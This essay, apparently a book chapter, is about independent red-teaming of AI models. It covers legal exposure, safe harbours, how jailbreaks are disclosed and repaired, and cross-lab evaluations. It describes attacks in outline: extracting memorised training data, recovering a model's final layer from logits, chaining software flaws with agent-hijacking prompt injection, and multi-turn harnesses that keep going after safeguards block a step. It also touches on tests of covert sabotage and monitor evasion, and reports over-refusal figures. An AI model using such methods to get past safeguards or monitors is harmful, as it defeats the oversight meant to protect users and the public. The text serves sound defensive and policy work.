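A student who finds a flaw without an invitation has probably already broken the company's terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the work that testers do, including jailbreaking. The most likely penalty is a ban. They knew of researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image company Midjourney had suspended, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting its "visual plagiarism problem". Such bans can cost hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and a student who needs the same account for the rest of her thesis could lose much more.

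A lawsuit is less likely but more frightening. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets them sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works.

In October 2024, the US Copyright Office refused researchers' request for an exemption from Section 1201. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" and that the refusal was no judgment on it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which sided with the researchers, therefore calls the result a partial win. The Office found that three common techniques don't by themselves violate the section: using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection,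 opening a new account after a ban, and getting around rate limits. Breaking encryption for research unrelated to security probably still violates it. The Office reviews exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. Companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover all AI testing, because a study of whether a chatbot gives racist advice isn't obviously about security.

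Some tests are illegal whatever the tester's motive. Generating sexual images of children is the clearest case, and a company can't give anyone permission to do it.

### The safe harbour proposed in 2024

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to offer researchers two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its published disclosure rules, and it can't be the only judge of whether they acted in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to ban them for their research. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of their access. Alternatively, the company could give reasons for each ban and let researchers appeal, ideally to someone independent.

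One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people did, judged afterwards, so someone who misused a model's answers would not be protected. This works well for lawsuits, which are slow anyway, but less well for bans, because a company that sees someone asking about nerve agents has to act before it knows what the person will do with the answers. Vetting would solve that problem for people at the chosen institutions, but the student would probably benefit more from a quick appeal.

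They also compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. According to Stanford HAI's summary, none offered comprehensive protection. Anthropic and Meta protected traditional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts, but kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. They found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear.

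Nearly two years later, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) still recommended safe harbours in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but only for researchers and auditors who follow established best practice. They also want to avoid a "liability gap".

### What the companies promise now

The next table shows where the student could send a jailbreak report. It draws mainly on *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, so both know the reporting system from the tester's side, and they want to change it.

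| Company | Where to report a jailbreak | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An email address for any jailbreak, and an open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | The general safe harbour excludes red teaming of models |
| OpenAI | A form for harmful content, and an invited bounty for biological and similar dangers | The bounty requires secrecy |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | Neither has a place to describe the method or guarantees any action |
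| Meta | No route in its vulnerability programme | The programme excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | Its bounty programme excludes problems with models |

Researchers who have an address for reporting a flaw may still get no answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging such reports because a written record could help someone sue them later. They have no direct evidence that this happened at xAI, and understaffing would explain the silence just as well.

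In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic promises not to sue people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to find and report vulnerabilities under the policy. It also promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. But the policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and sends jailbreak reports to a separate address, so people who report jailbreaks exactly as Anthropic asks can't be sure that either promise covers them.

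The newer programme for Fable 5 is better. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can take part without a secrecy agreement and publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic. They can also tell other affected companies. It doesn't pay participants, and it covers only cyber jailbreaks of one model.

HackerOne has written a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. Adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, which matters because the CFAA covers access without authorisation. The student should check whether the company has adopted the safe harbour before she starts.

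The safety chapter of the EU AI Act's Code of Practice (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits companies that sign it not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a released model or publishing the results. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are close to what Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had proposed. However, the commitment is part of a scheme in which evaluators apply to the company for free access, so a student who never applied may not be able to rely on it.

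### From discovery to publication

**Recording the flaw.** The student should keep the same records as an invited tester, including failed attempts. She should also note the date, the exact model and mode, and whether she used the website, the programming interface or another company's product. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers said they need such details to fix a problem, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or provide an open text box. She should stop once she has enough to prove the flaw, because collecting more dangerous answers adds risk but very little evidence.

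**Judging severity.** Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). In the draft Anthropic published, graders score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could learn the technique. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools, graders rate it CJS-0 without scoring the other factors. Otherwise, they add up the scores to get a level, which they can raise but not lower.

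The rating can therefore change even if the model doesn't. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

A technique that is already public gets the maximum score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. This is a reasonable way to measure immediate danger, but the student's discretion may make her discovery look minor. She should ask for the score on each of the four criteria as well as the total.

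A researcher who finds a flaw in one model can use a few mild requests to check whether the same technique works on other companies' models. Each test may break another company's terms, though, so she might prefer to send those companies the method and let them try it.

A researcher who finds a flaw that affects several companies has to report it to each of them. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. OpenAI's security bounty form has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Only three of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey accept anonymous reports.

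*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes a 90-day disclosure deadline as the industry standard for software, and Anthropic aims to follow it when Claude finds flaws in other people's code. Anthropic's policy for flaws in its own systems has no such deadline, and the company asks researchers to wait for written notice before disclosing them. Researchers should propose a date in their first message, or they may wait indefinitely.

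A researcher who publishes a flaw can usually describe the type of attack, the models and dates, the success rate and the company's response without including the prompts or the dangerous answers. Leaving these out will make her work harder for other researchers to check, so she could share the full record privately with a few of them.

### Two attacks on OpenAI's models

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that an odd, repetitive request could make ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and print text it had memorised in training, including some people's contact details. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. They confirmed that the passages were real by matching them word for word against a large collection of text from the web.

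The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August 2023 and published their findings 90 days later, on 28 November. Within about a week, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT was flagging the kind of request they had used as a possible breach of its terms. This blocked one way of extracting the data, but the model still contained the memorised data, which the researchers had warned would be much harder to fix. The change also meant that anyone who repeated the experiment risked breaking the terms.

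In the second case, Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. They did it with fairly simple algebra. A language model turns each prompt into a list of h numbers, called its hidden state. It then multiplies this list by a fixed matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W × hidden state

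The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the model calculates each list of scores from only h numbers. If h were 2, any third list would be a combination of two independent earlier ones. An attacker who collects more than h lists can therefore find h by counting how many are independent. The attacker can also recover W from the same lists, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

OpenAI didn't give customers the full lists of probabilities, but it showed them a few of the highest and let them raise or lower the probability of chosen tokens. Together, these features were enough to reconstruct the rest. The researchers found that the hidden states of the two models, ada and babbage, had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also worked out the size of the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden state but kept it secret, and estimated that extracting the model's last layer would cost less than $2,000.

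Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission before extracting layers from its models, checked the results with the company and deleted the data. They warned the other services they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before the paper came out in March 2024.

This attack was much closer to an ordinary software flaw, because it depended on particular interface features that the companies could restrict without retraining a model. But the restrictions hindered honest testers, who also use token probabilities to study how models behave.

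### Flaws without a complete fix

Publishing the details of a software flaw does less harm once the company has fixed it and customers can install the patch. But a company can block a particular jailbreak without removing the weakness behind it, so a detailed report may still help attackers find a variant. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

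A dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how poorly the usual disclosure process can suit frontier AI. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on 9 June. Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model that was less guarded. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone.

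At the time, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had seen a report it believed was the basis for the order, but it was already defending itself against a finding it should have had time to examine first. Anthropic hasn't explained how the government got the report.

Anthropic later tested the examples on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On the draft severity scale, such a finding would probably get a very low rating. Anthropic had an interest in a low rating, but anyone with the report could repeat the comparison. They would need to check that the other models' safeguards were working when they answered. If the same technique had bypassed the safeguards on every model, the comparison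 would show only that the flaw was widespread.

Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, with a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The suspension had lasted nearly three weeks, much less than the 90 days a company might expect to have to deal with a software flaw. The draft scale and the open reporting programme both resulted from this dispute.

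### Flaws that several companies share

The hardest case for the student is a jailbreak that works on many companies' models. If the first company fixes it in a week and she publishes then, she exposes every company still working on a fix. If she waits for all of them, one company that doesn't answer her email can keep the public uninformed for months.

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued early on that developers need a way to tell one another about serious risks and fixes. The Frontier Model Forum has since brokered an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share this information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to share more under the agreement and to publish how much they share. The student can't tell whether her report to one member will reach the others, and developers outside the Forum will need their own copy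 either way.

In 2025 Longpre and others proposed a standard flaw report and a Disclosure Coordination Center to deal with this problem. Myers reported that they were planning a prototype website and discussing a pilot of the centre with possible partners. The website, FLARE-AI, launched as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Its form has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and the site turns the answers into a machine-readable report. It also suggests which developers, security bodies and databases to send the report to. Only a few organisations have agreed to direct delivery so far, so the student may still have to download her report and send it to the rest herself.

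There has been less progress on the centre. The best model for it is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software flaws since 1988. It takes reports from researchers, contacts the affected companies and helps both sides agree on a publication date. FLARE-AI can send reports into that process, but in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for an independent body to grade jailbreaks and coordinate the response across labs.

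The US government also set up a coordination group in July 2026. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), it brings AI developers together with providers of essential services to deal with software vulnerabilities that AI systems find. A jailbreak is a flaw in the AI system itself, so the student can't assume the group would handle hers. Carnegie Mellon University expects FLARE-AI and the CERT Coordination Center to become part of this wider reporting chain. Until then, she will probably have to set one publication date herself, tell every company the date, and decide what to do if one doesn't reply.

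## Testing, fixing and testing again

An invited team can usually talk to the engineers who will fix the flaws it finds. Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until those engineers have fixed it and someone has checked the fix.

Suppose that three weeks before the launch, the ten testers in the hypothetical test plan find a jailbreak that works on 14 of their 20 requests.

### The repair cycle

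The company first reproduces the attack on the configuration the testers used. A model's answers vary, so one failed try proves little. If the jailbreak works 30% of the time, three tries will all fail about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The company needs nine tries to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it work once.

They then rate its severity. Some jailbreaks get past the safeguards but impair the model so much that its answers are of little use. So when OpenAI rated jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra, it checked whether an attack drew out help that its policies should block, and then how much of the model's ability remained. Sometimes nearly all of it remains. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak found by the company's automated search. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises,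 compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak.

Finding the cause takes longer because the safeguards have several layers. GPT-5.6 has refusal training, a fast classifier that picks out conversations on sensitive subjects, a slower model that reads those conversations and blocks dangerous answers, and a system that reviews suspicious accounts. The engineers have to work out why each layer missed the attack. In the hypothetical case, perhaps the fast classifier checks each message separately, and the testers had spread their request over several.

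The engineers could block the testers' exact wording the same afternoon. A lasting fix would run the classifier on the whole conversation, which takes more computing power and may block more harmless users. The engineers should therefore rerun the plan's 200 harmless requests as well as the harmful ones.

Next, someone who didn't write the fix looks for variants of the attack, such as the same idea in another language or on another subject. Finally, the outside team attacks the repaired system again, in the configuration customers will get. Even if all 20 requests now fail, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 14% (the 95% upper bound), so the team needs to try many more than 20.

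OpenAI describes how it signs off the safeguards as a whole. For Astra, an internal report went to the company's Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. Each repair also needs its own sign-off, and the engineer who wrote a fix shouldn't be the one who declares that it works. One sensible division would be:

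| Step | Who signs off | What they confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | The company's red-team lead and the outside team | The attack ran on the same configuration, enough times to count |
| Rate severity | A subject expert from outside the product team, with any disagreement from the testers on record | The rating reflects what an attacker would gain |
| Find the cause | The engineer in charge of each layer that missed the attack | The explanation predicts which other attacks should work |
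| Change the safeguard | The head of safeguards and the product manager | The fix works, and its cost to harmless users is acceptable |
| Search for variants | A tester who didn't write the fix | How many variants the company tried, and how many worked |
| Retest | The outside team alone | The launch configuration resists the old attack and new ones |
| Release | The safety group recommends, and a senior executive decides | Which flaws remain open, in writing |

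### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

A repair can be very quick. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and uses a computer for its user. According to OpenAI, early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in.

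The flaws looked useless at first because other protections in the product blocked them. CAISI then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, a kind of prompt injection, and the combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Accounts differ on who initially thought the two flaws were unexploitable. OpenAI writes that CAISI did, while CyberScoop attributes that belief to OpenAI's engineers. Either way, a team that rated each flaw separately would have given both a low priority. A severity rating should reflect what an attacker could do by combining a flaw with others, including those the company has decided not to fix.

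The repair was probably quick partly because the flaw was in software. Engineers can correct faulty code, and blocking one step stops an attack that depends on a chain of them. But correcting the code doesn't make the model itself harder to hijack, so a new software flaw could allow the same kind of attack. OpenAI doesn't mention whether CAISI tried its attack again after the fix.

### The biological safeguards

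The UK AI Security Institute spent much longer testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, from May 2025 through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning traces of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off account bans and some other protections so that testers could attack one part of the system at a time. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on the institute's findings.

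This work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some flaws required changes to the product's code, some were errors in how OpenAI enforced its policy, and some led to further training of the classifiers. The institute also found routes by which harmful content could enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Testers who attacked only the model would have missed these routes. The institute had also developed universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitors, which OpenAI kept and used to measure later improvements.

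Others also attacked ChatGPT Agent. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds, and that red teams found seven universal exploits before launch.

By the end of the summer, the institute considered the full moderation system substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many moderation flags. They could ignore the flags because OpenAI had switched off the bans. A real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing the attack. This result is more useful than a count of jailbreaks, but it depends on the company acting on the flags and on the attacker being unable to spread the work over many accounts.

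Both institutes also worked on Anthropic's safeguards. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, wrote that the institutes' research had led to concrete security improvements at both companies. UK AISI welcomed the companies' accounts of how the institutes had helped them find and fix weaknesses. A government institute has less reason than a company to exaggerate a fix, though it has an interest in showing that its tests are worth the money.

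### Six hours with GPT-5.5

In the spring of 2026, experts at the UK institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in tests where the model acted as an agent over several turns. According to OpenAI, the testers had used Codex to build a harness that continued the attack across turns, even after the safeguards blocked a step.

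OpenAI had chosen the requests, so the testers couldn't have picked easy ones. The six hours exclude the testers' years of practice. A beginner would need much longer to find the same attack, but might need only minutes if given the finished harness.

OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The institute couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group nevertheless found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and the company released the model.

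OpenAI says the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but this claim covers only those found in its other external red-teaming campaigns, which were separate from the institute's test. Outsiders had not confirmed that the universal jailbreak was fixed, though someone reading the system card quickly could easily conclude that they had.

The institute already had a working attack and needed only a correctly configured copy of the system to rerun the attack. The retest might have taken a day or two, and it's hard to see why the launch couldn't wait that long.

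### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave the institute more help with testing GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. The institute's testers could see the monitor's reasoning traces, the exact wording of the policies, and how the classifiers labelled each attempt. They tested in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system in response to each set of findings.

The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some allowed long agentic tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits for them, with no apparent loss of the model's ability. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected that further testing would reveal similar ones.

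Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June, and OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. That result alone does not show that the repair cycle had finished. The usual sign is a round in which a strong team's attacks fail, and the institute had not had one by launch. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the institute's warning alongside the more favourable result.

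OpenAI reports much better results for GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September. Four private organisations attacked it and found no jailbreak that got it to give forbidden help while leaving it able to do the work. The testers may still have got some forbidden answers.

OpenAI staff reran old cyber jailbreaks on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser engine into working attacks. Neither the old jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a qualifying exploit. But a search for new methods found more jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits. OpenAI was still testing the mitigations it had introduced for these.

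SecureBio tested the biological safeguards with harmful and harmless requests. Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The stricter safeguards also blocked more harmless requests, allowing 95.3% of them, down from 99%.

The card's chapter on safeguards includes no attack by either government institute on Astra's defences against misuse. The UK institute did study whether Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it had limited time and couldn't complete the agentic tests. The jailbreak results for Astra, a more capable model than GPT-5.6, therefore include nothing from the team that had broken GPT-5.6 in every round. The private teams' failure to break Astra is good evidence of progress, but that evidence would be much stronger if the institute had tried and failed too.

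The older results still matter because the two cheaper models OpenAI added on 22 September, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, have the same set of safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. The new models are better at refusing. GPT-6 Sol resisted 79.8% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI had built that set from attacks designed to break its earlier models, which makes newer ones look better. The institute expected more jailbreaks to turn up, and that still matters for the filters around these models.

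### How the cycle fails

A repair cycle can go wrong in several ways, and most of them leave traces in the system card.

| Failure | Sign in the system card | What would settle the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The patch blocks only the reported example | The company claims success against "this attack" or "the specific jailbreaks reported" | How many new variants the testers tried after the fix, and how many worked |
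| The retest used a different configuration | The test covers a prototype or an earlier checkpoint, while the claim is about the launched product | The version and settings for both |
| Nobody outside verified the fix | The company writes that it "mitigated" a finding, and no outside team confirms it | One sentence from the team that found the flaw |
| The release date ended the testing | The outside team's last reported round succeeded, or its results carry words such as "thus far" | The dates and results of the last round |

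A patch for a single example is the easiest of these fixes to mistake for a repair of the underlying cause. The universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found in GPT-5.6 succeeded 10% of the time against the early safeguards and 0% after further changes. The changes stopped that attack, while the institute's experts kept finding others. If the testers had written 50 variants after each fix and found that 12 still worked, readers would have learned far more from that result than from the 0%. OpenAI would also have learned whether its engineers had understood the cause.

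Configurations change so often that a retest can become outdated within weeks. By late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed October updates to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, a separate card for GPT-6 Cyber, and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. Outsiders can't repeat every attack on every version, but the company can at least rerun earlier attacks automatically and publish the results, as OpenAI did in part for Astra.

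A company may have nothing to hide even when no outside team has confirmed its fix. The details of a fix may help attackers, and a small outside team may have moved on to its next client. But a team can confirm a fix without describing it. METR and Redwood never verified OpenAI's fixes to its internal monitoring after the summer pilot, so readers have only the company's word for those too.

Suppose a team finds eight serious flaws in the first round of testing, three in the second and one in the third. The numbers are falling, so there is a reasonable case for launching after one more round. If the team instead finds five, four and five, the repairs aren't making the system noticeably harder to break, and a fourth round will probably find about five more. A company that publishes only the total number of fixed flaws, 12 in the first case and 14 in the second, makes the two cases look almost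 the same.

### Does a harder attack mean a safer model?

OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. This is reasonable, since a safeguard can be useful without withstanding unlimited effort. But the company then has to show how much effort an attack takes for different kinds of attackers.

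The best evidence that defences can improve comes from Anthropic's bounties, where universal jailbreaks became harder to find as the company redesigned its classifiers. OpenAI's results are more mixed. Attacks on its biological safeguards had become difficult by August 2025, but experts broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours the following spring, and often needed only hours to break those of GPT-5.6.

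The difference is probably due in part to the subject matter. Security professionals need much of the same help as criminals, so cyber filters have to let more through than biological ones. On a deliberately hard set of examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. Progress in one field is therefore weak evidence of progress in the other.

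The hours testers need are also a poor measure of a defence unless the testers and their access stay the same. The institute's testers could see why an attempt had failed, which real attackers can't, so its figures understate how long an outsider would need. Testers who return for every launch also get better at it, so if a team needs six hours two years in a row, the defence may have improved as fast as the team did.

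Automation makes the number of hours needed to find a jailbreak even harder to interpret. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once attackers can leave a search running overnight, computing costs may matter more than working hours. But the amount a developer spends on computing isn't a good measure of safety either. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of A100 processor time to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. AISI's experts still found jailbreaks within hours.

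The effort also has to be compared with how long a jailbreak lasts. Imagine a criminal who searches for a jailbreak, uses it until the company blocks it, and then starts searching again. If each search takes S days and each jailbreak works for L days, the criminal has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

L / (S + L)

The table compares a six-hour search, which takes one day, with a 100-hour search, which takes about 17.5 days at 40 hours a week.

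| Time needed to find a jailbreak | Company blocks it after 30 days | Company blocks it after 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97% | 67% |
| 17.5 days | 63% | 10% |

If the company only makes attacks harder, or only responds faster, the criminal still has a working jailbreak about two thirds of the time. Doing both cuts this to a tenth of the time. The calculation understates the risk, because a patient criminal could save up several jailbreaks, and someone who needs a single dangerous answer may get it on the first day. It also assumes the company notices the attack. A report on safeguards should therefore give the typical time from first use to detection and from detection to repair, as well as the hours testers spent.

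If a model becomes harder to jailbreak, that is good evidence that fewer people can misuse it. It is much weaker evidence that a well-funded group can't, because such a group can hire experts and use one universal jailbreak for many purposes. The risk also depends on what the model can do once jailbroken. According to OpenAI, Astra with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If breaking Astra's safeguards took 60 hours instead of six, far fewer people would manage it, but each of them could do more damage than someone with a jailbroken GPT-5.5.

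## When two teams test the same system

Tests of GPT-5.6 produced different results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing. OpenAI reported that one universal jailbreak had stopped working.

All three results can be correct, because the teams used different attacks and had different access to the system. But anyone who saw only one of them would misjudge how secure the model was, so it helps to have a second team check the first team's work and to know what kind of check it was.

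### Four ways to check a result

If one team reports that a jailbreak works on 14 of 20 harmful requests, a second team can repeat the test by sending the same prompts to the same version of the model. If the second team gets a similar count, the first team probably ran its test properly and wasn't lucky. Occasionally the company can check the result against the true answer, as OpenAI could when researchers extracted part of two of its models.

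The second team can also attack the same model with its own methods. This can reveal weaknesses that the first team never looked for, which a repeat can't do. But if the results differ, it's hard to tell why, because the teams may have done almost everything differently.

Regrading takes less work and doesn't require access to the model. The second team reads the first team's transcripts and decides which attacks succeeded. The two teams should then compare their lists of successes rather than measure their overall agreement. If two graders read 200 transcripts and find 12 successes each, with six in common, they agree on 188 transcripts, or 94%, but on only six of the 18 that either of them counted as a success.

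Finally, outsiders can review the method without running anything themselves, as they did for gpt-oss. They may catch a design flaw that an exact repeat of the test would reproduce. However, they have to trust the company's account of what it did.

### Joint tests by governments and companies

When the American and British AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, each used its own tasks and methods. Together they tested more than either could have alone, but a difference between their scores could have come from the tasks as easily as from how each team ran them.

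In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testers from several countries, ran a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. The members found that small differences in method and techniques for making the model run more efficiently could both change the results. They were measuring general abilities such as academic knowledge, where right answers are fairly easy to recognize, while red teams must also decide what counts as harm.

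OpenAI and Anthropic met all these difficulties in the summer of 2025, when each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's released models. Both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company also tested its own models for comparison, so all six models went through both sets of tests.

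The companies relaxed some of the filters around their models for each other's tests, so the results describe how the models themselves behaved. Customers of the finished products may have had more protection.

Anthropic's main test used an automated auditor, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 that played the user and invented situations for the model being tested. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested. Once the auditor had given them standing instructions that encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 usually needed only a simple request to give detailed help with bombs, drugs and terrorist attacks. o3 was much more resistant, and on most of Anthropic's tests it did about as well as the best Claude models or better.

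OpenAI's main jailbreak test was a version of the public benchmark StrongREJECT, with 60 forbidden questions each disguised in about 20 ways. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also did clearly worse than the other models on this test. This agreement is good evidence that the two models were easy to misuse, because the companies used very different methods and OpenAI had no reason to make its own models look bad.

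### Grader errors and different definitions

In the same test, o3 and o4-mini at first seemed slightly more robust than the two Claude models. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that mistakes by the automated grader explained most of the gap.

In one case, a landlord who despised certain groups of people wanted help hiding that contempt from prospective tenants. Sonnet 4 bluntly refused, and the grader counted this as resisting the attack. Opus 4 instead explained how to screen tenants lawfully and what fair housing law requires. The grader counted this as a successful jailbreak, although the landlord got no help discriminating. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude.

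OpenAI's correction is easy to believe because the error had favored its own models. It would have been even better if Anthropic's staff had graded the same transcripts.

Whether some of the other answers count as failures depends on whose rules apply. One forbidden question asked for the most effective ways to promote racism, and a disguised version asked what had worked in the past. Both Claude models answered the disguised version with a list that included segregation laws and propaganda. OpenAI presents these answers as failures, but many history teachers would disagree. OpenAI chose questions on subjects that its own policies prohibit, so it was partly testing whether Claude followed another company's policies.

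The two reports' results also seem to conflict on which company's models refuse too often. In Anthropic's main test, o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, at about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 refused far fewer.

The two findings are compatible. Anthropic counted refusals to do harmless work, such as routine computer security. OpenAI counted how often a model declined to answer a factual question, such as a sculptor's birth name, when it couldn't look anything up. The same model can rarely refuse harmless work but often decline to answer factual questions.

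### Different settings in the two reports

The reports disagree more seriously about o4-mini. OpenAI found that it resisted jailbreaks about as well as o3, while Bowman and colleagues found it more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse. One possible reason is that StrongREJECT mostly uses single disguised requests, while Anthropic's auditor held a long conversation. o4-mini may have been good at recognizing disguised requests but bad at continuing to refuse over many turns. Neither company tested this explanation.

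Each company knew its own models better, and this affected the results. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a text-only harness it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes using tools in about 6% of conversations. In a separate test of whether a model could carry out a harmful task without a monitor noticing, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to their set-up, which didn't preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns, so they don't claim that OpenAI's models are much worse at sabotage.

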